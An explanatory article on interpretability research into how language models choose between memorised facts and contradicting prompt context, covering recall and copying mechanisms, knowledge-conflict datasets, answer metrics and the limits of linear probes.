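# How language models choose between memorised answers and context, and how to test and change that choice

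## Memory, context and the parts of a language model that carry them

A large language model predicts the next piece of a text from the text before it. It can answer a factual question using what it learned in training or information in the prompt. Training stores many facts in the model's weights, the numbers that stay fixed while the model runs. What the model can answer from its weights alone is its parametric knowledge, or memory. Information stated in the prompt is contextual knowledge, or context. Usually the two agree, or only one is relevant to the question. A knowledge conflict is a prompt whose context supports a different answer from the one the model gives from memory.

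Suppose a prompt opens with the false sentence "The capital of France is London" and then asks "What is the capital of France?" Without the opening sentence, any reasonably capable model answers Paris. With it, some models answer London, the context answer, and others still answer Paris, the memory answer. The source choice is which of the two a model gives, and it can vary within the same model. Fouilhé, Asher and Muller (2026), in *Memory vs. Context?*, tested 31 models on conflicts about capitals and found that changing only the form of the question could shift the rate of memory answers by up to 95 percentage points. The largest shift was in Qwen3-14B, between a plain question and a sentence beginning "Of course, the capital of".

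Neither memory nor context should take priority in every case, because either can be wrong. Memory goes out of date. Fouilhé and colleagues give the example of Argentina's footballers, who were world champions from 2022 until Spain beat them in the 2026 final. A model whose training ended before that match has to rely on the prompt for the current champions. But context can be false, and sometimes an attacker has planted the falsehood in material that the model will read (prompt injection). In that case the user wants the model to keep to what it learned in training. One conversation can also require both sources. *Controllable Context Sensitivity and the Knob Behind It* (Minder, Du and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a user who pastes in an opinion article and asks for its main argument, which requires context, and then asks what critics would say, which requires memory. A method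 for changing the model's choice should therefore be able to push it towards memory as well as towards the prompt.

### How a transformer arrives at a word

The models in question are all transformers. A transformer cuts the text into tokens (words or parts of words) and turns each token into a vector. From then on each token position has its own running vector, the residual stream, to which every layer adds its output. For position $i$ and layer $\ell$:

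$$x_i^{\ell} = x_i^{\ell-1} + a_i^{\ell} + m_i^{\ell}$$

Here $a$ is the output of the layer's attention heads and $m$ the output of its MLP. An attention head moves information from earlier token positions to the current one. It computes a weight for each earlier position, takes a weighted average of the information there, and adds the result to the current position's vector. The MLP, the feed-forward part of the layer, works on one position at a time. The words "London" and "France" both come before the final position in the prompt, so they can affect the answer there only through attention. GPT-2 small, which is often used in this research because of its size, has 12 layers of 12 heads and vectors of 768 numbers. Pythia-6.9B has 32 layers of 32 heads and vectors of 4,096 numbers.

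After the last layer, the model compares the vector at the final position with a stored vector for each vocabulary token. Each comparison gives a score called a logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. For a conflict prompt, the useful number is the logit difference, which is the context answer's logit minus the memory answer's. If the difference is 0, London (the context answer) and Paris (the memory answer) are equally probable. If it is 2, London is $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as probable as Paris.

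Because the final vector is a sum, the logit difference is one too. Write $u$ for the stored vector of a token, $N$ for the last position and $L$ for the last layer, and leave aside a rescaling step just before the end:

$$\Delta = (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Paris}}) \cdot x_N^{L} = (u_{\text{London}} - u_{\text{Paris}}) \cdot \Big(x_N^0 + \sum_{\ell} a_N^{\ell} + \sum_{\ell} m_N^{\ell}\Big)$$

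Every head and every MLP therefore makes its own contribution to $\Delta$, positive if it favours London and negative if it favours Paris. Yu, Merullo and Pavlick (2023) use this decomposition in *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* to find heads that favour one source. The decomposition counts only direct contributions, so it misses a head's effect on the inputs to later components, which may matter just as much.

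Applying the same comparison to the vector at a middle layer gives a rough estimate of which answer is ahead at that point. Researchers call this method the logit lens, and it is least reliable in the early layers.

### Recall from memory

The standard account of recall comes from Geva, Bastings and colleagues (2023), in *Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models*. They tested GPT-2 (the version with 1.5 billion parameters) and GPT-J (6 billion) on about 1,200 queries per model, such as "Beats Music is owned by", all of which the model completed correctly. They propose that early MLPs first add many of the subject's attributes to the vector at its last token. Information about the relation ("is owned by") then reaches the final position. Finally, attention heads in the upper layers use the information at that position to extract the attribute that fits the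 relation from the subject's vector. In the French example, the vector at "France" comes to encode Paris along with much else about the country, information about "capital of" reaches the end of the prompt, and an attention head there extracts Paris.

To measure enrichment, Geva and colleagues read the subject's vector through the logit lens and counted how many of the top 50 tokens occurred in Wikipedia passages about the subject. The share came close to half in the later layers. Zeroing the output of ten consecutive early MLPs cut this share by about 88%, while doing the same to attention cut it by less than 30%. When they blocked the final position from attending to the subject in the middle and upper layers, the probability of the right answer fell by up to 60%. Blocking attention to the other words lowered it by 35–45%, and did so at earlier layers, which indicates that the final position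 takes in information from those words before information from the subject.

The evidence for extraction is a little weaker. For 68.2% of the queries, at least one attention layer's update to the final position had the model's eventual answer as its top token, compared with 31.3% for MLP layers. The answer ranked around 1,000th on average in the subject's own vector, so the heads select it rather than passing along the top-ranked token. For about a third of the queries, no attention layer produced such an update, so the account is less certain there.

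For capitals, *Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes two heads that carry the country's name to the final position. One of them also maps countries to their capitals through its own weights. The other has no such mapping and is active in many tasks, including some that a model can solve from the prompt alone, so taking part in recall does not make a head a "memory" component.

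The account also fits some model families better than others. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) repeated the experiments on 17 models. In GPT-2 XL and Llama-3.2-1B, early MLPs mattered most, as expected. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more than MLPs. Restoring the early attention outputs in a run with a scrambled subject brought the right answer back, but severing those same layers hardly weakened it. The results agreed only after a blunter intervention, zeroing five layers at a time. So "MLPs store the fact, attention fetches it" is a fair first description of GPT-style models but a doubtful one of Qwen, a family that supplies much of the evidence on how models choose between memory and context.

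### Copying from context

To answer "London", a model has to carry a word from one part of the prompt to another. The best-understood mechanism for this is the induction head. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) defines it by two behaviours on a repeated sequence of random tokens. The head attends to the token that came after the current token's earlier occurrence (prefix matching), and its output raises the logit of the token it attends to (copying). For example, if A B occurred earlier and A appears again, the head makes B more likely to come next.

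This takes two heads in different layers. Suppose the prompt reads "The capital of France is London. The capital of France is". At the position of "London", a head in an early layer records the previous token, "is". The prompt also ends in "is". There, a head in a later layer attends to positions whose recorded previous token matches the current one, so it attends to "London" and raises that token's score. One layer would not be enough, because the vectors at "London" and at the end of the prompt initially have nothing in common to match on. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reproduces the mechanism in about the smallest model that can implement it, with two attention layers of one head each and no MLPs.

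Real prompts rarely repeat text so exactly. After "What is the capital of France?" there is no literal match to find, so copying requires matching by similarity. Olsson and colleagues propose that induction heads in large models do this too, but describe their evidence as causal for small models and mostly correlational for large ones. Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025), in *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, later found heads that copy whole lexical units rather than single tokens and work in parallel with the token-level heads. With the token-level heads disabled, models paraphrased text that they would otherwise have copied word for word. A context answer can therefore reach the end of the prompt by more than one route, and blocking one does not necessarily prevent copying.

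### A switch, or two answers that compete

Minder and colleagues argue that any reasonable account of the source choice must include at least three steps, in no fixed order: the model retrieves the memory answer, retrieves the context answer, and chooses which one to give. Recall supplies the memory answer, Paris, and copying supplies the context answer, London. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) provides some direct evidence that these are also separate processes in question answering. It extracts one set of components for answering from context and a different set for answering from memory. Researchers disagree about how the model chooses between the two answers.

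Addition alone may settle the choice between memory and context. Recall raises the score of Paris, copying raises the score of London, and the model gives the answer with the higher score. Ortu, Jin and colleagues (2024) take this view in *Competition of Mechanisms*. They gave GPT-2 small 10,000 prompts of the form "Redefine: iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by" and used the logit lens to track both answers' scores through the layers. The context answer won in 96% of cases. At the final position, both scores rose together from below 1 in the early layers to around 15 at the end, and the context answer began to take the lead only after the fifth layer. However, the heads that favoured memory worked mainly by lowering the context answer's score rather than raising the memorised answer's. Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition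 of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B but found much less specialisation among the heads of Llama 3.1 8B.

The alternative is a source switch, an internal variable whose value decides the source choice. Minder and colleagues propose one in the form of a single direction in the residual stream, and they looked for it in Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2 9B and Mistral 7B. A toy formula makes the contrast plain. Let $c$ be the support that copying gives to London and $m$ the support that recall gives to Paris, both positive. On the competition hypothesis,

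$$\Delta = c - m,$$

while with a switch $s$ between 0 and 1,

$$\Delta = s\,c - (1-s)\,m.$$

When $s = 1$, the model answers London, no matter how strongly its weights support Paris. When $s = 0$, it answers Paris, even if the prompt repeats the false sentence many times. Because $s$ carries no information about either city, the same setting should also work for Poland and Warsaw.

Two findings are consistent with both hypotheses. Yu and colleagues found that Pythia and GPT-2 models answer from memory more often when the country is common in the training text. Competition explains this, since common facts should have a larger $m$, but a switch could also take the strength of the memory as one of its inputs. Fouilhé and colleagues found that in every model family they tested, the two answers separate clearly only in the second half of the network. This fits late competition, but it also fits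 a switch that takes its value earlier, in a form the logit lens cannot detect, and acts on the answers later.

An intervention can mislead in a similar way. Suppose adding a vector makes a model answer London instead of Paris, and also makes it choose the context's answers over Warsaw. The vector may be $s$, or it may strengthen copying in general, which raises $c$ for every fact and leaves $m$ unchanged. To tell these apart, a researcher would have to check whether adding the vector also lowers the support for Paris, and whether subtracting it raises the support for Paris or only lowers the support for London.

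A model can also face conflicting answers without any context, when its weights hold inconsistent facts about the same subject. Pham (2026) studied this in four models in *Where Knowledge Collides*. The conflicts mostly arose and ended within the final layers, and Pham found no single universal circuit for handling them. A switch between memory and context couldn't settle these conflicts, so models must have another way to reach one answer. This doesn't show whether they also use it when the prompt contradicts memory.

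### Predicting the choice, changing it, and finding what the model uses

Three questions are easy to confuse. The first is whether an observer can predict from a model's activations if it will answer Paris or London. The second is whether she can change that answer by editing something inside the model. The third is whether the unedited model uses what she edited to choose its answer.

A probe, which is a classifier trained on activations, can predict whether the model will give the memorised answer or follow the context. It can succeed by detecting something that only correlates with that choice, such as how confidently the prompt words its false sentence. Changing the answer requires an intervention, which can be replacing an activation with one from another run (activation patching), adding a vector to the activations, or editing the weights. If the answer changes, the experiment proves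 that the output responds to the intervention. But an added vector may push the activations to values they never take in ordinary use, in which case the experiment shows a way to force the answer without showing how the model normally arrives at it.

*How Do Language Models Choose Between Context and Memory?* (Shih, Winnicki and Cao, 2026) examines this gap. The researchers compared prompts that make the same false claim with different authority, such as "The grass is definitely purple" and "an unverified rumor". This difference alone shifts models between context and memory. Exchanging only the naturally occurring values along one direction in each of eight layers reproduced 30–68% of the shift, depending on the model. In another set of tasks, about states and countries, the level of authority could be read almost perfectly from the activations, yet intervening at any single layer moved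 the source choice by less than 4 percentage points, compared with a natural shift of 45 to 49. Intervening at one layer is a weaker test than intervening at eight together, so the model may still have used the information in a more distributed way, and the near-perfect readout could not settle whether it did.

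## Making the two sources disagree and recording which one wins

To study the source choice, researchers compare runs where a model answered from memory with runs where it answered from context. They need prompts on which the two sources disagree, and they must label each answer by its source. The two groups of runs should also be alike in other respects. If most of the memory answers concern France and Japan while most of the context answers concern Nauru and Palau, a difference in activations may only reflect how famous the countries are. Fame would then be a confounder, a factor that varies with the source choice and that researchers can mistake for a source switch.

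### From a known fact to a labelled answer

The researcher first asks the model each question with no context and keeps the facts it gets right. This has to be done separately for each model, as *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* (2026) does in comparing conflicts posed through text with conflicts posed through images. Otherwise, a model that never learned a fact can look like one that strongly prefers context. When Fouilhé and colleagues tested conflicts about who wrote a book, small models almost never gave the true author, but GPT-2 models and Pythia models of up to 2.8 billion parameters couldn't name the authors without a false sentence in the prompt either. In *Entity-Based Knowledge Conflicts in Question Answering*, Longpre, Perisetla and colleagues (2021) used a weaker filter, keeping questions that a model answered correctly with the original passage in the prompt. A model can pass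 that test by reading the answer in the passage, without having memorised it.

A correct answer without context may still be a guess. *Fact Recall, Heuristics or Pure Guesswork?* (2024) counts a prediction as exact recall only if it completes a fact, the model is confident in it, and no shortcut explains it. One common shortcut is to infer the answer from the subject's name. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* (2026) illustrates factual recall with "Virginia State Route 33 is located in", where the answer is Virginia, and Yu and colleagues use "Apple A5 is created by". A model with no knowledge of the road or the chip could get both right. A conflict prompt built on such a fact is a poor test of memory against context, because both candidate answers appear in the text and the model can copy either one.

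Asking for each fact in several wordings exposes some lucky answers and finds some facts that a single wording misses. In *Taming Knowledge Conflicts in Language Models*, Li, Chen and Tong (2025) asked models to name book authors with no conflicting context, first in a standard wording and then in randomly drawn paraphrases. Llama 3 8B rose from 55.6% correct to 82.3%, while Gemma 2B fell from 73.0% to 57.1%. It is reasonable to keep a fact only if the model gets it right in most wordings, though the results then apply only to facts the model knows well.

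The false alternative should be of the same type as the true answer, such as a city for a city or a date for a date. When Longpre and colleagues put a name where a number or date belonged, their question-answering model kept the original answer at least 83% of the time on questions resembling its training data. But an alternative of the right type can still be implausible. *Three Regimes of Context-Parametric Conflict* (Jeripity Venkata, 2026) drew alternatives at random from the same category, and one of them credited *Breaking Bad* to a director who died in 1954. A model may reject that claim because it is impossible, even if its memory of the real director is weak.

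The conflict prompt should then differ from the clean one only in the added context. For one of its datasets, *Which Knowledge Should LLMs Trust?* (2026) puts an altered passage before an unchanged question. Yu and colleagues put a single false sentence, such as "The capital of Poland is London", before the question, and made 62,992 prompts by pairing countries with other countries' capitals. Fouilhé and colleagues rebuilt the set with 47,299 prompts, leaving out pairs in which the city meant to be false was also a correct answer.

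They also ran a control that deserves wider use, changing the sentence to "is not London". A model that uses the sentence's meaning should then stop choosing London, since the context no longer supports it. Pythia-12B mostly did, preferring the mentioned city over the true capital on 9% of prompts, down from 51%. Pythia-160M's rate barely changed, going from 96% to 97%, which suggests that the smallest model's "context answers" are little more than repetitions of a city it has just seen.

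The last step is to label the answer as memory, context, both or neither. Yu and colleagues checked which city's name appeared in the generated sentence. That method has trouble with "The text says London, but the capital is Warsaw", which names both cities. Strict matching can miss variants of an answer. Longpre and colleagues inspected 40 answers that had matched neither candidate after a same-type swap, and 20% were variants of one of the two, such as "Amsterdam" for "New Amsterdam". Nearly half were invented answers that appeared nowhere in the passage. *Slow to See, Slow to Suppress* uses a language model to label answers, which lets it accept paraphrases and return "neither".

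These leftover answers are too common to discard. In Yu and colleagues' main test, Pythia-1.4B gave the context answer 26% of the time and the memory answer 43%, which leaves about 31% for neither, even though the paper puts the share of prompts answered with one of the two cities at 80% or more. Longpre and colleagues summarise behaviour with the memorization ratio,

$$M_R = \frac{p_o}{p_o + p_s},$$

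where $p_o$ is the share of original (memory) answers and $p_s$ the share of substitute (context) answers. For Pythia-1.4B it would be 43/69, or 62%. Now imagine an intervention that turns half of the context answers into nonsense and does nothing else. The ratio rises to 43/56, or 77%, and the model appears to rely more on memory without giving one more memory answer. Reporting all the shares avoids this.

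The labels are often badly unbalanced as well. If 98% of the answers follow the context, a probe can be 98% accurate by always predicting "context", without having learned anything. Yu and colleagues sampled 100 prompts of each kind, ten from every tenth of the frequency range, to balance both the answers and the frequencies.

### What the main datasets vary

| Dataset | What contradicts memory | What to watch for |
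|---|---|---|
| NQ-Swap | A real passage in which another name replaces the answer | The rest of the passage still fits the true answer |
| CounterFact | One sentence linking the subject to a false object | Some subject names contain the answer |
| Fakepedia | A generated paragraph that states or implies a false fact | Its makers checked the facts against GPT-2 XL only |
| ParaConflict | One false sentence, or a fluent passage built around it | The passage also repeats the false answer |

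NQ-Swap uses Longpre and colleagues' method and has about 4,000 items, according to *AdaCAD* (2024). Its questions are ones people asked Google, so it resembles real document reading more than the other datasets do. However, its altered passages contain evidence for both answers. In one, the United States declares war on Taiwan on April 6, 1917, but the date still points to Germany.

Each CounterFact entry contains a subject, a sentence template, the true object and a false one. It has no passage, so the researcher has to write the false sentence. The short format suits work on internal mechanisms, where the aim is to find what information each token position holds.

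Monea, Peyrard and colleagues (2023), in *A Glitch in the Matrix?*, built Fakepedia from 21,308 false facts. They started from ParaRel, a collection of fact templates also used in probing studies, and kept facts for which GPT-2 XL ranked the true answer first. A language model then wrote a paragraph for each false version. They tested models with two-option questions, presenting the options in both orders. With no instruction to rely on the text, Mistral 7B chose the context answer 90% of the time, while Llama 2 7B chose it 1% of the time. When the paragraph only implied the false fact through an intermediate step, Mistral 7B's rate fell to 49%. Because the test had no "neither" option, this could mean that the model split evenly between the two sources or that it was guessing.

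ParaConflict, from Li and colleagues, varies the strength of the context but keeps the fact fixed. It covers six relations, including capitals, book authors and company founders, with roughly 200 or 500 items each. Gemma 2B gave the true answer to 78.1% of questions without a conflict, 11.3% after one false sentence, and 0.2% after a coherent passage. Fouilhé and colleagues found that the passage made all 31 models they tested answer from the context more often, by 1 to 57 percentage points.

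For the Pythia models, repetition alone may account for most of this effect. The passage about France names Beijing three times before the question, and Fouilhé and colleagues also found that stating the false sentence twice brought every Pythia model to between 85% and 97% context answers. Separating repetition from coherence would require testing an incoherent passage with the same number of mentions.

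### Answer rates, logit differences and pairs

The answer rate, the share of generated answers with each label, is closest to what a user sees, but it is coarse. An intervention may remove most of a model's preference for London over Paris without changing any answers, so the rate stays the same.

The logit difference does register such movement, but it normally compares only one token per answer. If San José and San Salvador both begin with the token "San", the difference at that token is zero. *Expert-Aware Causal Tracing of Factual Recall in Sparse MoE Language Models* therefore keeps only items whose two answers are single tokens with a sufficient margin between them. (It subtracts the false answer's logit from the true one's, so its sign is the reverse of the one used here.) These filters make the measurement cleaner but exclude multi-token names and cases where the two answers score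 similarly.

For longer answers, researchers can score the whole string. Fouilhé and colleagues compare the log-probabilities of the two complete city names. *What LLMs Do in the Shadows* (2026) picks the answer with the lower average loss per token, so that a name doesn't lose just because it is long, and finds that the context answer wins on 88% of NQ-Swap items for Qwen3-8B. Each of these comparisons is a forced choice between two answers, so London can win by being seven times as probable as Paris even when some third word is far more probable than either.

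Fouilhé and colleagues compared generated answers with forced choices on the same models. The two methods' memory rates correlated at about 0.98, but their context rates at only about 0.73, mainly because models sometimes generated a third answer. A forced choice is therefore a fair substitute for a generated answer when measuring how often a model uses memory, but a poorer one when measuring how often it follows the context.

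Pair accuracy is for experiments on control. Minder and colleagues build pairs of prompts with the same context and question but opposite instructions about which source to follow. With $\hat{y}$ for the model's answer, $a_c$ for the context answer and $a_m$ for the memory answer, a pair scores

$$\mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(\text{follow context}) = a_c] \times \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}(\text{follow memory}) = a_m].$$

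A model that always follows the context gets half of the prompts right but none of the pairs. In a less extreme case from Jeripity Venkata, DeepSeek V3 repeated the false answer on 63 of 100 items even when told to use its own knowledge. That limits its pair accuracy to 37%, though its accuracy averaged over the two instructions could still be as high as 68%.

### What else moves the choice

Yu and colleagues found that models rely more on memory for common countries. Fouilhé and colleagues tested 31 models and found the same effect in 17. In Pythia-1.4B, the share of answers from memory rose from 11% for the rarest tenth of countries to 67% for the most common tenth. Qwen3-14B showed no such trend, but it gave at most 2.4% memory answers in any tenth, so any trend could only have been small. Its base version (the model before post-training) is better evidence that the effect isn't universal,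 because it gave 21–32% memory answers in every tenth, with no upward trend. In models that do show the effect, an activation that predicts which source the model uses may encode only how familiar the country is.

How common the false answer is also matters, but studies disagree on the direction of the effect. Yu and colleagues found that models followed the context less often when it named a common city such as Beijing than a rare one such as Palikir. Longpre and colleagues found the reverse for names of people, on questions close to their model's training data, where the model adopted more popular substitutes more often. The studies differ in models, answer types and measures of popularity, so either result may hold only in its own setting. Both results make the identity of the false answer a confounder, because a signal read after the model has processed "Beijing" may reflect the city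 itself rather than the choice between memory and context.

Facts also differ in how often they change. *Understanding the Interplay between LLMs' Utilisation of Parametric and Contextual Knowledge* (2026) reports that, contrary to what one might expect, false context overrides facts that never change more easily than facts that change regularly. Jeripity Venkata tested for a related effect using the number of edits to each subject's Wikidata entry and found none after controlling for popularity. That test used mostly stable facts, such as who directed a film, and counted edits to the whole entry, so it doesn't refute the earlier result. A dataset that mixes capitals with current office-holders could still produce a "source" signal that actually separates stable facts from changing ones.

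Wording has the largest effect in Fouilhé and colleagues' data. Qwen3-14B answered from memory 0.0% of the time in "Q:" and "A:" format and 95.0% of the time after "Of course". Without "Of course", a prompt ending in "The capital of Poland is" produced memory answers 71.0% of the time. That rate is odd if induction heads dominate, because the ending repeats the false sentence word for word, which should make copying easy. Across the same wordings, the rate for GPT-2 models varied by only 7 to 16 points.

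A probe trained on a mix of prompt formats could score very well just by recognising the format. Qwen3-14B gives almost no memory answers in one format and almost no context answers in another, so mixing them is an easy way to get both classes, but the format then nearly determines the label. The format is also easy to detect where researchers usually read activations, at the end of the prompt, because one format has "A:" there and the other has "is".

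Even irrelevant text affects whether a model answers from context or memory. Fouilhé and colleagues inserted 128 tokens about plant cells between the false sentence and the question, which raised Pythia-2.8B's share of context answers from 29% to 93%. Moving the false sentence to just before the question lowered it to 41%. But the same kind of insertion reduced context answers by 28 percentage points in Qwen3-4B and by 39 in the 3-billion-parameter base model of the Ministral-3 family. Differences in prompt length or in the position of the false sentence can therefore change which source a model uses, regardless of the fact being tested. Activations also change with length and position.

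Larger models tend to give more memory answers, partly because they can recall more of the facts. Across the 31 models, the rank correlation between size and memory rate was 0.53. Without a conflict, Pythia-160M recalled 13% of the facts and Pythia-12B recalled 53%. The correlation was 0.48 for capitals and 0.43 for official languages, which nearly all but the smallest models can recall, and 0.77 to 0.81 for the other relations. Monea and colleagues found the opposite trend among Llama 2 models, where context answers rose from 1% at 7 billion parameters to 73% at 70 billion. If a component seems to govern the choice in a large model and is missing from a small one, the small model may just lack the facts.

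Post-training, the further training that turns a base model into an assistant, has no consistent effect either. On average, it lowered memory answers by 12.7 points in Qwen3 and raised them by 20.9 points in the instruction-tuned Ministral-3 models. Memory answers fell by 5.0 points in the reasoning versions of Ministral-3, but the test used raw text without chat formatting and allowed only ten generated tokens, which is not how reasoning models are normally used. Internal differences between a base model and its assistant version may likewise reflect the prompt format each one expects.

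### Whether the model has already committed to an answer

Jeripity Venkata argues that studies disagree because they put models in different situations, and sorts these into three regimes. In Regime 1, the model sees one document and answers, and the document's quality should matter most. In Regime 2, the model's own answer is also explicitly present, and the result should depend on how well the model knows the fact. In Regime 3, the task states which source to use. The tests covered three closed commercial models (GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Flash) and two open-weight ones (DeepSeek V3 and Llama 4 Maverick). They used 450 questions, split into three equal groups by how many Wikipedia page views the subject had. These models are far larger than those in most work on internal mechanisms, and the experiments looked only at their answers.

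When a single false sentence came before the question, GPT-5.5 followed it 98.4% of the time. When the model had first given its own answer in an earlier turn, the rate fell to 84.0%, and the subject's popularity began to matter. GPT-5.5 then followed the false sentence for 94.6% of the obscure subjects and 71.0% of the famous ones. Llama 4 Maverick's rate fell from 84.6% to 53.8%, while Gemini's barely changed. When a single prompt instead included the earlier answer, introduced by "You said", GPT-5.5 still followed the false sentence 98.2% of the time.

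Jeripity Venkata attributes that last contrast to the structure of the conversation, but only the two-turn version told the model that a new source disagreed. Given how strongly wording affects smaller models, that announcement may explain part of the contrast. The popularity effect is also hard to interpret, because the analysis did not control for whether the model had answered correctly without context. Accuracy without context was only 40–62%, and in the single-turn version Llama followed the false sentence on 83.0% of the questions it had got wrong, compared with 56.6% of those it had got right.

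For Regime 3, each model answered 100 questions under both instructions. All five followed the document essentially every time when told to use only the document. When told to use their own knowledge, they gave the false answer in 6% to 71% of cases. Those rates appear to exclude answers that matched neither the false answer nor the memorised one. Gemini's overall rate is 11.8%, but its results by popularity add up to 6 false answers in 100, and the two figures agree only if the overall rate was calculated from 51 answers. About half of Gemini's answers would then have matched neither, some of them perhaps because the scoring could miss short surnames. The instruction to use their own knowledge clearly reduced the models' false answers, but it is much less clear how often it produced the memorised ones.

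The regimes are useful for classifying prompts, but their boundaries aren't strict. Yu and colleagues' prompts belong to Regime 1, where knowledge of the fact should matter little, yet the subject's frequency had a large effect in many of the models Fouilhé and colleagues tested. Llama 4 Maverick also followed a lone false sentence more often for obscure subjects (94.7%) than for famous ones (72.0%). Jeripity Venkata never varied document quality directly, so the claim that it decides which source wins in Regime 1 rests on a comparison of other people's studies.

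The classification matters most when comparing internal signals across studies. Minder and colleagues' prompts include an instruction about which source to use, and Yu and colleagues' prompts don't. A direction that separates the two prompts in an instructed pair could encode the instruction, and a model given no instruction might resolve the conflict without using that direction.

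## What a probe for the knowledge source can and cannot show

Once a researcher has conflict prompts labelled by the source of the answer, she can check whether the model's activations differ between the two groups before the answer appears. A probe puts a number on that difference. In its usual linear form, it multiplies an activation vector $x$ by learned weights $w$ and turns the result into a probability:

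$$P(\text{context answer}) = \sigma(w \cdot x + k), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

She fits $w$ and $k$ on some of the prompts and counts correct predictions on the rest. Because the probe doesn't change how the model runs, probing takes little compute, but the result is only an association between activations and answers on the prompts she tested.

### Predicting the source for unfamiliar relations

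Tighidet, Mogini and colleagues (2024) made the most direct attempt at such a probe in *Probing Language Models on Their Knowledge Source*. They tested Phi-1.5, Pythia-1.4B, Mistral-7B and Llama3-8B, starting from the 5,313 subject-relation pairs in ParaRel. They first had each model complete every fact with no conflicting context in the prompt. They counted each answer as the model's memory, even if it was wrong, because they wanted to know what the model had learned rather than what is true. They then dropped facts whose subject resembles the answer, such as "Croatia's official language is Croatian", which left about 3,600.

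For each remaining fact, they took as false alternatives the three other answers that occur with the same relation and to which the model gave the lowest probability. A model is therefore unlikely to give the false answer from memory, but some of the resulting claims are odd, such as "The Kingdom of Hungary had its capital as Connecticut". The prompt states the false fact and then repeats the sentence up to the missing word: "Bill Gates is the founder of Apple. Bill Gates is the founder of". They labelled each of the model's answers as context, memory or neither, and discarded those labelled neither.

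The linear classifiers read three kinds of activation in every layer: the attention heads' output, the MLP's output and the MLP's inner activations. They read these at the last token of the false object ("Apple"), of the subject in the query ("Gates") and of the relation in the query ("of"). The models followed the context much more often than memory, so Tighidet and colleagues kept only as many context answers as there were memory answers. This left about 2,000 prompts per model, on which guessing would score 50%.

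The vectors have between 2,048 and 14,336 coordinates. With so few examples by comparison, a linear classifier can fit almost any labelling of its training prompts, so only its accuracy on new prompts is informative. Tighidet and colleagues made the test demanding by sorting the relations into eight groups, such as geography, religion and media, then training on seven and testing on the eighth. They also kept similar subjects and objects from appearing in both the training and test sets. A classifier that had only learned that questions about capitals tend to get context answers would gain nothing from this when tested on religions.

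The best result was 87%, for Pythia-1.4B at the relation token in layer 15. MLP activations generally predicted the source better than attention outputs did. The classifiers therefore detect a signal that carries over from one kind of fact to another.

The exact figure is less reliable. It is the highest accuracy among about a thousand combinations of model, layer, activation type and token. The binomial margin for 87% on 2,000 prompts would be about ±1.5 percentage points, but the choice of which context answers to keep had a much larger effect. When Tighidet and colleagues changed the random seed for that sampling, the standard deviation of accuracy was up to 11 points in some cases. Memory answers are so scarce that two seeds select almost entirely different sets of context answers to compare with them. The researchers report that their conclusions held for every seed.

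As a control, they also trained classifiers on the first token of the prompt, which scored about 50%. Each token attends only to itself and earlier tokens, so the activation at "Bill" depends on "Bill" alone. It can't reflect the false claim or the model's familiarity with Bill Gates, because both depend on later words. The control therefore rules out clues in the first word but barely tests whether familiarity with the subject explains the classifiers' accuracy. A stricter control would probe the last token of the subject's first mention, just before the false object. The false claim isn't complete at that point, so any accuracy above 50% would have to come from the subject or the wording before it.

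Familiarity is a serious rival explanation. Tighidet and colleagues looked up how often each subject occurs in The Pile, a public text collection that Pythia was trained on and that they used as a stand-in for the other models' training data. In all four models, the subjects of memory answers were significantly more frequent than those of context answers. The study balanced the labels but not the subjects' frequencies. Holding out relation groups doesn't solve this, because a probe that detects fame in companies could also detect it in countries. In their limitations section, they write that the study mainly measures correlation and doesn't explain the underlying process.

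### Detecting the conflict, then the choice

Zhao, Du and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Residual Stream of Language Models Under Knowledge Conflicts*, trained two probes at the last position of the prompt, mainly on Llama3-8B with NQ-Swap. The first was trained to distinguish prompts whose passage contradicts the model's memory from prompts whose passage supports it. Its accuracy was at chance in the early layers, began to rise around layer 8 and peaked at about 90% at layers 13 to 14. The second was trained only on conflict prompts, to predict whether the model would give the context answer or the memory answer. It improved until about layer 16 or 17.

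Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model detects the conflict before it decides which knowledge to use. That may be right, but the two peaks in probe accuracy don't establish it. The probes have different labels and training sets, and one task may be harder for a linear classifier. The model could also determine its answer gradually over ten layers, in which case the layer where the probe does best would show where the outcome is easiest to read rather than where the model determines it. To show that detection affects the choice, researchers would have to alter the conflict signal at layer 14 and find that the choice changes in later layers.

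It is also unclear whether the first probe detects a conflict with memory. NQ-Swap's altered passages, such as the one about war with Taiwan, are strange, and a probe could separate the two groups by that strangeness alone. Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in Llama2-7B on two other datasets, so it is less likely to be a quirk of NQ-Swap. A cleaner test would swap names in passages about facts the model never learned. If the probe still classified the altered passages as conflicting, it would be responding to the text itself, because the model would have no memory for the text to contradict.

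### Three other ways to score well

Even if a probe predicts the source choice with 90% accuracy on new prompts and passes every check on its training data, it might not be detecting a switch that selects the source.

A probe may predict the source only because the activations it reads and the model's choice have a common cause. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, give the example of refusal. Activations at some layer may predict that a model will refuse a request only because a concept encoded in an earlier layer affects both those activations and the refusal. For the choice between memory and context, the model's familiarity with the subject is an obvious candidate. If a researcher pooled the most common and the rarest tenth of countries in Fouilhé and colleagues' results for Pythia-1.4B, 86% of the memory answers would be about common countries. A probe that detected only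 whether a country is well known would therefore catch most memory answers without detecting anything about their source.

The signal might also be a by-product that no later component uses. After the last attention layer, no information can move between positions, so whatever a probe finds at "Apple" in the final MLP output cannot affect the answer at the end of the prompt. In earlier layers, the signal may or may not be used, since a transformer doesn't clear out information after its last use. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu et al., 2026), a survey of research on how models work internally, lists such leftover information among the reasons why high probe accuracy doesn't imply causal relevance.

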